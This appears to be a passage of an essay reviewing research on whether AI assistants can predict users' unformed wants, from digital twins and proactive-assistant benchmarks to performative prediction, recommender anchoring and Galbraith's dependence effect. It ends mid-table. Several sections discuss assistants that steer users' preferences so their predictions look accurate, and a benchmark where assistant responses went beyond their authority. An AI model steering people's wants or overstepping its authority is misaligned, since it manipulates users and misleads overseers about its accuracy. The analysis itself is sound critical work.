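The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to write them. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same earlier choices, an agent using them predicted 73 percent of the new choices, which was not significantly different from the result for an agent using the choices directly. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants'. Claude wrote more about expected value, while the participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it.

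Choices were the better guide for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Such a person might take a sure prize over an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, then switch to the bigger prize when both chances shrink to a quarter of what they were. A preference for certainty that comes and goes like this is hard to describe. For people who never showed such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

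Participants were also not clearly better than chance at picking the agent that suited them. When they had to choose one to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one.

Past choices do help, but they improved the agent's predictions by only nine points over what it could guess about anybody. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, and two were old questions with the prizes multiplied by ten. Mara has never had to decide whether to join a choir or anything much like it, so her assistant would have to work from other kinds of choices. This kind of inference is hard for language models. In the tests in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), they were better at following preferences that users had expressed than preferences they had to infer for a new situation.

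### Language models that imitate one person

In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given one person's answers to many questions and tries to answer new ones as that person would. Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. On questions from a long-running social survey, the agents matched people's answers 83 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But agents that knew only basic demographic facts reached 74 percent.

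*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results from a much larger test. The researchers ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and had each person's digital twin answer the same new questions. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scored 0.83.

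| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |

Once the model had basic details about someone, such as age and politics, hundreds of further answers from that person added almost nothing to this score. They helped slightly more with telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20 across questions, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

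A twin can score 75 percent and still know little about its human because most people answer a given question in roughly similar ways. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of the accuracy comes from this. They divide an answer into parts:

answer = the average person's answer + this person's general tendency + this person's particular response + noise

Suppose people rate the idea of joining a choir 5 out of 10 on average, and Mara rates it 8. One of the extra points might come from her habit of rating everything a little high, and the other two from something specific to her and choirs. An assistant that claims to know Mara needs to predict those two points.

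In one of the surveys Ahn and colleagues used, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. Particular responses made up 55 percent of the variation around the average answer, general tendencies 6 percent and noise 39 percent. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the variation in particular responses, while the twins recovered about 10 percent. In all four datasets they examined, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the twins.

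These results support the first premise of the case for anticipation and weaken the second. People seem to have fairly stable responses to particular things, although some of that stability could come from remembering their first answers. But the twins mostly failed to predict those responses. They did far better on questions about government policy than on the rest, which fits Ahn and colleagues' suggestion that a person's record helps with a new question only when it contains something related. The record may therefore be of little help in predicting how someone would respond to an option unlike anything in it.

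A company with many users can also draw on how other people responded. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on other participants' answers to the same question, and it explained 15 percent of the variation around the average, compared with 5 percent for the twin. No model could have explained more than about 61 percent, because the other 39 percent was noise. An assistant that knows how thousands of people responded to choirs could therefore do better than one that has only read Mara's mail, but it would still miss most of what makes her different from them.

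The newest models in that comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Better ways of using a person's record may help more. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system that learned which past answers mattered for which questions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57 to 62 percent in one round of the survey. But a model can also raise that share by guessing the most common answer more often. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

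Personal data can even make suggestions worse. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had a user's profile left out useful options more often than models without one, and what they left out varied with traits such as gender and age. An assistant that knows Mara stays in and plays recordings might suggest more recordings.

### Who will especially like whom

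Matchmakers have tried to predict unformed wants for centuries, since nobody can already want a particular stranger. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether machine learning could do it. In the study, 350 American undergraduates filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, looks and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each went on about a dozen four-minute dates and rated how much they desired each person.

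Joel and colleagues divided each rating much as Ahn and colleagues later divided survey answers. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 9. Ben is choosy and gives ratings one point below average, while Laura is popular and gets ratings two points above it. We would then expect Ben to give Laura a 6. If he gives her an 8, the extra two points reflect his special liking for her. Dating companies charge people to find this special liking, which varied more than choosiness or popularity did.

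Using the questionnaires, the models explained 4 to 18 percent of the differences in how choosy people were and 7 to 27 percent of the differences in how much others liked them. They explained essentially none of one person's special liking for another, and most did worse than guessing that every pair would like each other equally.

The method could detect special liking when Joel and colleagues gave it the students' impressions from just after each date. It then explained 16 to 29 percent of that liking, and the most useful impression was a feeling of chemistry. Feeling chemistry with someone is already very close to desiring them, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (2022) found that people's sense of being compatible with someone they had just met was among the best predictors of later romantic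 outcomes.

The failure might not be permanent. Joel and colleagues suggest that special liking could come from many tiny interactions between two people's traits, which would take many thousands of daters to detect. Their students were also alike in age and background, so the models could not learn even that people prefer partners near their own age. And a year of someone's mail might reveal more than a questionnaire does. But language models haven't solved the problem so far. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) had models act out speed dates in the roles of real participants, then predicted which pairs would match. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simulated dates scored 0.60 and an ordinary statistical model using the same information scored 0.61.

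Whether someone will enjoy a choir is easier to predict than whether they will like a stranger. Much of what makes a choir pleasant is the same for everyone, and an assistant can learn from reviews and attendance whether a choir is friendly. It can probably also tell whether Mara enjoys most things she tries. But if she joins for company, a good deal will depend on whether she gets on with the people standing near her. The speed-dating results suggest that an assistant can't learn this by reading beforehand, though one rehearsal might reveal it.

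### Tests of proactive assistants

None of this research tested assistants that decide for themselves when to help. Several groups tested such assistants in 2026, but mostly with wants that people already had.

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mainly by students, and tested whether models could predict when someone was about to ask an AI system for help and what they would ask. Longer records of a person's activity improved the predictions. The correct answer was always a request the person went on to make, so a model could be at most a few minutes ahead of the user and got no credit for a good idea that would never have occurred to them.

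In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Mara's case. They invented 50 people with mail, calendars, chats and files, and tested ten models in 400 situations where nobody asks for help. A quarter of the situations contained an "opportunity", an optional benefit that leaves the person no worse off if missed. Human annotators found 73 percent of the best model's responses acceptable. Across all ten models, they found 56 percent of responses to opportunities acceptable. Of the responses they rejected, 61 percent came too early or went too far. Responses to opportunities were the most likely to come too early, at 24 percent.

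A response is acceptable here if an outsider considers it well timed, useful and within the assistant's authority. This standard is sensible for reminding someone to buy sun cream before a trip. But the users are invented and can't find out whether they enjoy something, so the score measures whether help looks reasonable, not whether anyone would be glad of it.

Noticing the right moment is much harder in live video. The best of twelve model configurations in *Omni-Life* (2026) handled only 4.5 percent of the videos entirely correctly. Google's Gemini got 78 percent of the content right when it answered direct questions, but it stepped in at only 3 percent of the moments when help was needed.

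### Friends, relatives and Mara herself

An assistant can be useful without being right every time. It might only have to predict a user's unformed wants better than the people who would otherwise guess them.

Friends and relatives are not especially good at predicting what someone would want. In 1993, the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students what their Christmas presents had cost and what they were worth to them, apart from sentimental value. He estimated that the presents were worth between a tenth and a third less to the students than they had cost. Friends and partners chose fairly well, while grandparents, aunts and uncles chose worse. Other economists later surveyed different people using a different method and found that they valued their presents above the price, so the size of the loss is doubtful.

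In an experiment that Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn published in 2011, some givers chose a present from the recipient's online wish list and others came up with their own idea. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both kinds equally, but recipients preferred what they had listed. On average, then, a want that someone has voiced is a better guide than a giver's own idea. There can still be exceptions, such as a guitar that someone would never have asked for but plays for forty years.

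People also make mistakes in predicting their own feelings, which psychologists call *affective forecasting*. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people usually overestimate how strongly, and for how long, events will affect them. In their 1998 study with colleagues, young academics expected that getting a permanent post would make them much happier for years, but those who had got one in the past were about as happy as those who hadn't. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error arises because people predict how they will feel about the event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error remains when the questions match.

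Mara would have to predict how her liking for something will change, and people seem bad at that too. In a small 1992 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people eat the same food every day for about a week. Their predictions of whether they would come to like it more or less were almost unrelated to how their liking actually changed.

Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues tested a simple remedy in 2009, also with speed dates. Before meeting a man, each woman saw either his photograph and profile or a rating from a woman she didn't know, who had already had a date with him. The women who saw the rating made errors about half as large when they predicted how much they would enjoy the date. Yet most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

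This is compatible with what Joel and colleagues found. A stranger's rating reveals how likeable a man is in general, and that was enough to beat a woman's own imagination. Mara's assistant could help her in the same way. If nine out of ten nervous beginners at this choir were still happy there a year later, that is probably better evidence than her feeling that she would hate it, even if the assistant knows nothing special about her. It would be wrong about one beginner in ten and couldn't say which. (Whether being a better forecaster would entitle it to book her a place is another matter.)

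The advantage is clearest for enjoyment, since thousands of people can report whether they enjoyed something. Endorsement depends more on what else a person cares about, such as those weekends in Leeds. Mara's own judgment about endorsement may be worth more than the average beginner's, and there is much less evidence that anyone can predict it.

### Patients who never formed a preference

When a patient is unconscious and can't be asked about treatment, doctors in many countries turn to a relative, who should predict what the patient would have chosen and choose that. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) calls this the "counterfactual question". Most people leave no written instructions, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes, and those that exist often don't cover the situation. A 2006 review by David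 Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 percent of the time.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a computer program that would use data on what similar people want to estimate what a patient would choose. Later proposals would add the patient's own messages, records and past decisions. Changing preferences would limit even a very good predictor. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), around 30 percent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody foresees.

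Critics also object to calling the result the patient's preference. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues that such predictions "differ categorically from preferences that patients have deliberately formed" and authorized others to use. For example, a man may never have thought about whether he would rather live at home on a ventilator or die sooner without one. A program that estimates an 80 percent chance that he would choose the ventilator is predicting an unformed want, not reporting a decision he made. His answer might have depended on how the doctor described life on a ventilator, and nobody can check the estimate against his real answer. Researchers can test the program on healthy volunteers, but the volunteers may form their preferences only when asked.

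The objection shows that the prediction lacks the authority of an instruction from the patient, but not that doctors should ignore it. Someone must decide, and the alternatives are a frightened relative's guess or the doctor's own opinion. If the man said throughout his life that he wanted as much time as possible with his children, an estimate that accounts for this at least connects the decision to what he cared about.

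That defence works because the man can't answer and the decision can't wait. But Mara can answer a question about the choir over breakfast, and she can go to next week's rehearsal if she misses this one.

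## How a prediction can produce the want it predicts

If the assistant asks Mara over breakfast whether she would like to join a choir, the question gives her the idea. If she decides by evening that she would, the assistant's question will have helped produce that answer.

A record of acceptances has the same weakness. If 70 percent of people say yes when an assistant suggests a choir, the company can't tell from that figure how many already wanted to sing, or how many of the others would have come to want it without the suggestion. Collecting more acceptances won't help, because the company would need to know about people who didn't get the suggestion.

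The *baseline* is what a person would have come to want if the assistant had done nothing, or something neutral. An *induced want* is one that someone's intervention caused. The term implies no blame, since a friend who drags someone to her first opera may induce a lifelong want. But the case for anticipation starts from a fact that holds before the assistant acts, and a want the assistant induced is doubtful evidence of such a fact.

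### Predictions that change their own outcome

Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* when making it changes the thing it is about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues built a theory of such predictions for machine learning in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

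In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can affect them. If Mara's assistant calculates the chance that she would join a choir and does nothing with the result, the prediction is private. If the assistant suggests the choir because the chance is high, the prediction affects her even though she never sees it.

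Grunberg and Modigliani wanted to know whether a public prediction could still come true, and so did Herbert Simon, who was working on election forecasts. They proved that some prediction always will, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction. An invented example shows how. Suppose 20 percent of an assistant's users would join a choir if it made no prediction, and each percentage point that it publicly predicts adds 0.6 of a point:

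share who join = 20 + 0.6 × predicted share

If the assistant predicts that 80 percent will join, 68 percent do. If it predicts 50 percent, 50 percent do, and the assistant looks perfectly accurate even though its prediction caused 30 of those 50 percentage points.

The company doesn't have to aim for 50. Suppose it begins by studying users it has left alone, and correctly finds that 20 percent of them join. The assistant announces 20 percent, and 32 percent join. The engineers conclude that the prediction was too low and retrain the system on the new data. It now predicts 32 percent, and 39 percent join. The next two rounds bring 44 and 46 percent. Each retraining corrects a real error but also moves the prediction further from what people would have done unprompted.

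Perdomo and colleagues proved that this sort of retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, including that people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company collects there give it no reason to doubt its model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for models that work well on the data they bring about.

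Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a system has not influenced people's wants. A standard test of a forecaster is whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that of the people it gives a 70 percent chance of saying yes, 70 percent do. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one can always find predictions that shape outcomes and remain calibrated, and that this is often no harder than ordinary machine learning. Someone who compared such predictions with the outcomes could easily believe that the system had only predicted them well, without influencing them.

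Perdomo also shows that such a system's predictions can be uninformative about individuals. Suppose that telling people they have a 50% chance of joining leaves them so undecided that they are equally likely to join or not. If an assistant tells everyone this, half of them join, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated. But the prediction is the same for those who join and those who don't, and a different prediction might have left most people sure whether to join.

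Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the general point by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error after release = error on people as they were + change in error caused by releasing the model

A model can reduce the first part by learning what people are like, and the second by steering them so that they become easier to predict or more like what it predicted. The case for anticipation depends on the assistant succeeding through learning, but a record of correct predictions includes successes from both learning and steering. Whether training rewards a system for steering its users is a separate problem.

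### Asking people what they intend to do

This theory shows that predictions can create their own evidence, but not how strongly real suggestions influence people. Psychologists have measured the influence of asking people what they intend to do, which is milder than a suggestion, and call it the *question-behaviour effect*. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes an experiment in which asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the exercise they reported two months later by 12 percent. In another experiment, asking people about their drinking cut their alcohol consumption a year later by 18 percent.

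Most effects are modest. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of a group who do something from 50 percent to about 60 percent. The effect was larger among students and for behaviors that were easy and socially approved. Since researchers publish successes more readily than failures, the true average may be lower. In a commentary on that analysis, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that their own review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using such questions in public health limited.

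The breakfast question is the kind that tends to have some effect, because joining a choir is respectable and a free trial makes it easy. But most people who answer a question about exercise already think they should do more of it, so the question may only remind them of a want they already have. Wood and colleagues found little support for the usual explanations of the effect, so it is hard to know how much of the effect would carry over to someone like Mara, who has no intention to be reminded of.

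Even if the effect carries over, it is a weak reason not to ask Mara. She can say no to a question, and the assistant would have to guess if it didn't ask.

### Showing people a predicted rating

Many recommender systems show people a personal forecast, such as "we think you would give this 4.5 stars". In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether such forecasts affect how much people like what they then watch. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and told others that the prediction was 1.5. In fact, the researchers had assigned the numbers at random.

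| What viewers learned | Average rating they gave |
|---|---|
| Forecast of 4.5, shown before the episode | 3.48 |
| Forecast of 4.5, shown after the episode | 3.43 |
| No forecast | 3.22 |
| Forecast of 1.5, shown after the episode | 2.88 |
| Forecast of 1.5, shown before the episode | 2.78 |

The forecast affected viewers' ratings about as much when they saw it after the episode as when they saw it before. A forecast seen afterwards can't have changed how they felt while watching, only the rating they gave or how they summed up the experience when asked. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences are malleable, but this result is better evidence about ratings than about enjoyment.

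Another group learned that the recommender system was in early development and its forecast was tentative. The gap in ratings between people shown high and low forecasts then shrank to 0.25 stars, which could easily be chance. This fits research on shopping, where anchors have the most effect when people think the number is informative.

In a later experiment, 61 people read jokes alongside predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars from the real forecasts. For every star they added or removed, people's own ratings moved by about a third of a star in the same direction. Recommender systems learn from such ratings. Suppose a system predicts that Mara will like something one star more than she would have. If the prediction leads her to rate it a third of a star higher, the system's error looks a third smaller than it was.

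Forecasts also affect what people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants offered for digital songs. They did so even when everyone had to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price. Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) reports that each extra star raised what people would pay for a song by 10 to 15 percent.

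But most of the effect may come from the number itself. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports no discernible bias when people saw lists of recommended items without ratings. The bias returned when numbers were added to the lists. This suggests that "there is a choir near you" would affect Mara's rating of the choir less than "we think you would give this choir 4.8 stars".

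In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) found even less influence on what people chose. They gave 1,107 people, nearly all of them university students, enough money to buy two songs from a list of ten. The songs were American hits of 1968 that hardly any of the students knew. Some participants saw star ratings or download counts, and others got a personal recommendation after buying their first song. Participants took their time, nearly 17 minutes on average. The ratings, counts and recommendations led people to listen more but made no real difference to which songs sold. Sales did depend on a song's place on the screen and whether people had to scroll to reach it.

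These results may differ because the experiments set different tasks. Someone who has to price a song needs a number, and a star rating supplies one to start from. Choosing two songs out of ten only requires comparing them, which people can do by listening. The shopping experiments on coherent arbitrariness found the same pattern, in which an arbitrary number changed what people would pay for the products but not how they ranked them.

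Mara is in a harder position than the students were, because she can't sample ten evening activities in 17 minutes. If an assistant mentions a choir but not pottery or badminton, it gives the choir the best place on the screen.

### Telling people that a suggestion is meant for them

A suggestion can also affect how people see themselves. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic finding that people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to give again. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, suspected that a targeted advertisement could have the same effect without a label. A person who knows that an advertiser chose her because of what she did online may wonder what the advertiser saw in her.

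In one of the four studies described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that they were seeing it because of their browsing, told others that it was because of their age and gender, and gave a third group no explanation. Students who thought their browsing was the reason were the most likely to take the advertisement as a sign that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and the most likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender had no such effect, presumably because it implies nothing about a person's tastes.

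The label also affected behaviour beyond the product. In another of the studies, people who received a targeted advertisement for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as greener and were more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause afterwards. But a label worked only if it was plausible. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

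It is reasonable to learn about oneself from someone who has been watching, since a doctor or an old friend can notice a pattern that the person has missed. The students who saw the restaurant's advertisement made a mistake only because it was the same whatever they had looked at. An assistant that had actually studied Mara's year would be a better source than that advertisement.

Mara has some protection because she will only believe a label she finds plausible. No message will persuade her that she has always been a rugby player. But a plausible label can still be wrong. She would probably believe an assistant that told her she was a singer at heart, even though its evidence shows only that she likes to listen.

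### Liking something because one seems to have chosen it

Suppose Mara taps "yes" to a trial place without much thought. She may then be keener to sing than she was a minute earlier, because she now thinks of the choir as something she chose. Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choices change preferences in this way. In the usual *free-choice* experiment, people rate a set of things, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down.

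Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that this would happen even if choosing had no effect on people's preferences. Suppose Mara rates two recordings 7 out of 10 each. Ratings are imprecise, and she actually likes the Bach slightly less than that and the Tallis slightly more. If asked to choose, she will probably take the Tallis. When she rates them again, the Tallis's rating is more likely to rise than fall, and the Bach's to fall than rise. An experimenter would conclude that choosing the Tallis had made her like it more, when the choice had only revealed that she already liked it better.

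Izuma and Murayama (2013) confirmed this with a simulation in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, added random errors to their ratings and choices, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Ratings of the chosen items rose and ratings of the rejected ones fell, although no preference had changed. Chen and Risen found the same pattern in real people by having them rate everything twice before choosing. The second ratings had already moved towards people's later choices, so those choices couldn't have caused the shift.

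To answer the objection, researchers need a choice that carries no information about the chooser's tastes. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only nonsense, so people were choosing at random without knowing it. They liked a destination more after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice.

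Individually, these studies have rather weak results. Izuma and Murayama combined four that had dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier review of the older experiments had found an average of 0.61. So choosing seems to change preferences, but less than half as much as psychologists had thought.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues instead used a card trick. Forty people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of the six she had secretly swapped in the other face. People noticed only about a third of the 120 swaps, even counting those where they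 claimed afterwards to have found something odd. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, an effect known as *choice blindness*.

Later in the session, they chose from the same pairs again, this time with no tricks:

| What happened the first time | Second choice matched the first |
|---|---|
| They got the face they chose | 93.3% |
| They got the other face | 56.6% |
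| They got the other face and noticed | 82.5% |
| They got the other face and did not notice | 43.8% |

When people missed a swap, they later chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. But people may have been more likely to miss a swap when they had no strong preference, so the safer comparison is between 93.3 percent and 56.6 percent, which includes every swap whether or not anyone noticed. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because the researchers decided at random which choices to reverse, whatever people's tastes.

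People had also spent longer looking at the swapped face, which might have been enough to make them like it. Johansson and colleagues tested this by openly giving another group the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. This group's second choices matched their first 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for people who had been tricked in a similar experiment without ratings. Looking longer may have helped a little, but believing they had chosen the face mattered more.

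Johansson and colleagues think people partly work out what they like by observing what they do. On this view, Mara's tap on "yes" becomes evidence to her, as well as to the assistant, that she wants to sing. If the assistant later refers to "your decision to take up singing", it makes that evidence seem stronger without adding any true information. But participants in the experiment only chose between photographs of strangers, then chose again in the same session. Their choices didn't commit them to anything like giving up their Tuesday evenings.

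Some evidence suggests that the effect also spreads to related preferences. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed an opinion on something serious, such as abortion. People were more likely to agree with an opinion if it came from the candidate they had picked, whether the opinion was left-wing or right-wing. If the same holds for hobbies, one careless tap could make Mara warmer towards other things she associates with choirs, so the assistant's next few suggestions could look well chosen too.

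### A test with three groups

None of these experiments shows how much of the 70 percent acceptance rate an assistant has produced, but a company could find out by leaving some people alone. Suppose it randomly divides 3,000 users with data like Mara's into three groups of 1,000 (the *arms* of the trial). The assistant never mentions choirs to the first group. It tells the second group when the choir meets, what it costs and whether it takes beginners. It gives the third group the same information plus the message "this is for you". Six months later, the company counts how many people in each group have come to want to sing in a choir. The figures here are invented.

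| Group | Number who come to want it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 120 | 12% |
| Neutral information | 250 | 25% |
| Information and "this is for you" | 300 | 30% |

The 30 percent in the third group then divides up as follows:

30 = 12 that were coming anyway + 13 from the information + 5 from the label

A company that sent the full message to everybody would see only the 30 percent. It would see the same figure for an activity that 2 percent of people came to want on their own, 5 percent after getting plain information, and 30 percent after being told it was for them. In that case, 25 of the 30 points would come from telling people it was for them.

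The assistant induced 18 of the 30 points if the baseline is silence, and 5 if the baseline is neutral information. Someone who thinks a message about a choir is as harmless as a poster in a library will care mainly about the 5, while someone who objects to unrequested suggestions will care about all 18. The first premise of the case for anticipation fits the 12 points best. It probably covers most of the 13 too, if those people would have responded the same way to a colleague or a poster. It doesn't easily cover the 5, because those wants appeared only when the assistant told people what they were like.

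These figures describe groups and don't show which individuals the messages changed. If the messages put nobody off singing, then of the 300 people in the third group who want to sing, 120 would have wanted to anyway, 130 needed the information and 50 needed the label. None of the 300 could tell which of these was true of them, and neither could the assistant. If the label did put some people off, the figures wouldn't show it, because a label that persuaded 8 people in every 100 and put off 3 others would also produce a gain of 5 points.

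With only 1,000 people in each group, chance differences between them mean the true effect of the label could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. The groups also have to stay separate, because if people who hear about the choir tell friends in the no-contact group, the company will overestimate how many wants would have formed anyway.

The wants in the first group are hard to count. If researchers ask those users whether they want to sing in a choir, the question may introduce them to the idea, and some may form the want while answering. The company could instead count the people who join a choir, but that would miss people who would love to sing but work when the choir meets.

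"Coming anyway" also means coming within six months. If the company waited five years, the 12 percent might grow to 20 as people moved house, made friends or saw a concert. That would mean the assistant had only hastened some of the wants that the company credited to the information.

The test measures what the label adds for people who already have the facts, so the 13 and the 5 are not general measures of the effects of information and labelling. "This is for you" might have no effect on someone who knew nothing else about the choir, or it might have a much larger one. To find out, the company would need a fourth group that got only the label.

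The word "neutral" is the hardest to justify. Every sentence in the plain message can be true and still influence what people want. "Beginners welcome" will attract some people, and a mention of the cold church hall will put others off. Somebody also chose to send a message about a choir rather than pottery. Even without the words "this is for you", users know that the assistant reads their mail and may assume that it had a reason for choosing them, just as the students did with the restaurant advertisement. Some of the 13 points may therefore come from a label that users inferred.

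The company could tell the second group that it had picked them at random, which would remove the unspoken label but might also make the choir seem less worth considering. It could copy the wording of an ordinary poster, but that wouldn't be neutral either, because choirs write posters to attract singers. Any version of the message shapes wants to some extent, so the designers have to choose one and argue that it is close to what people would ordinarily come across. A company that wants its assistant to look harmless has a reason to make the neutral message as warm as possible, because a warmer message raises the 13 and shrinks the 5.

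## What advertising research shows about created demand

Economists have argued for decades about whether people benefit from satisfying wants that advertising created. The third premise of the case for anticipation, that fulfilling a predicted want would benefit the user, depends on the answer. If Mara wants to sing only because her assistant persuaded her to want it, a place in the choir will satisfy her want, but that may be poor evidence that the assistant has helped her.

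### Galbraith's dependence effect

In the 1950s, the usual defence of ever higher production was that people still had unsatisfied wants. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, argued that this defence fails in a rich country. His argument has three premises:

1. Economists defend higher production by pointing to the wants it satisfies.
2. This defence works only if people would have the wants without the production.
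3. In a rich society, production itself creates more and more of the wants.

John Kenneth Galbraith concludes that economists can no longer assume people are better off when a country produces more, because the extra goods may only satisfy wants that production created. He calls this link between production and wants the *dependence effect*.

Galbraith thinks production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and companies advertise. A hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he wants food, but a company launching a new breakfast cereal has to pay for a campaign to make people want it. Galbraith took the size of advertising budgets as a sign of how much work it takes to create wants. A later edition of the book puts American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion.

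John Kenneth Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Finding him shirts and squash makes sense if he can't help having demons, but if he bred them himself, he might do better to keep fewer.

Galbraith concludes both that created wants are not urgent and that whoever creates a want can't defend themselves by pointing out that they satisfied it. His own story about a town doctor supports only the second conclusion. The doctor knocks down pedestrians with his car to keep the hospital full, while a kindly citizen collects money for more beds. The injured pedestrians need those beds urgently, no matter who injured them, but the doctor can't claim credit for treating them.

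### Hayek's reply

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, argues that a want can be important even if people have it only because others produce the thing they want. He accepts that most wants are like this, and thinks innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before someone had written one, and Hayek would not have formed a taste for Jane Austen on his own. Schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry, and few people think this makes the poetry worthless.

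The British politician C. A. R. Crosland, who called himself "wholeheartedly a Galbraith disciple", rejected this step. He pointed out in a review that governments had to run publicity campaigns to get people immunized against typhoid and diphtheria. People badly needed these vaccines, but their own demand for them was weak.

These examples refute the claim that created wants are not urgent, but they don't show that satisfying a created want is good evidence of benefit. We think immunization is good for people because it prevents typhoid, and we would think so even if nobody wanted it. Readers go on enjoying novels for years and urge their friends to read them, which is evidence that novels benefit them. In both cases, we have evidence of benefit besides the want. An assistant that got Mara to want a choir couldn't rely on her having said yes, and would need similar evidence that the choir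 was good for her.

Another of Hayek's objections matters more for assistants. He argued that no single producer can determine what people want, although Galbraith writes as if producers do. Each producer competes with rivals who are also trying to make their goods attractive, and customers choose among them all. Hayek thought that even if each customer were under pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh that pressure. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine what its customers want.

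### How economists judge one extra sale

Economists who study advertising disagree about what an advertisement does to the person who sees it. Suppose a singing course costs £100. Before Mara sees an advertisement for it, she would pay at most £70, so she wouldn't buy it. Afterwards she would pay up to £120, and she does buy it. Economists have three main accounts of what happened:

| What the advertisement did | How Mara fares |
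|---|---|
| Informed her | She gains £20 |
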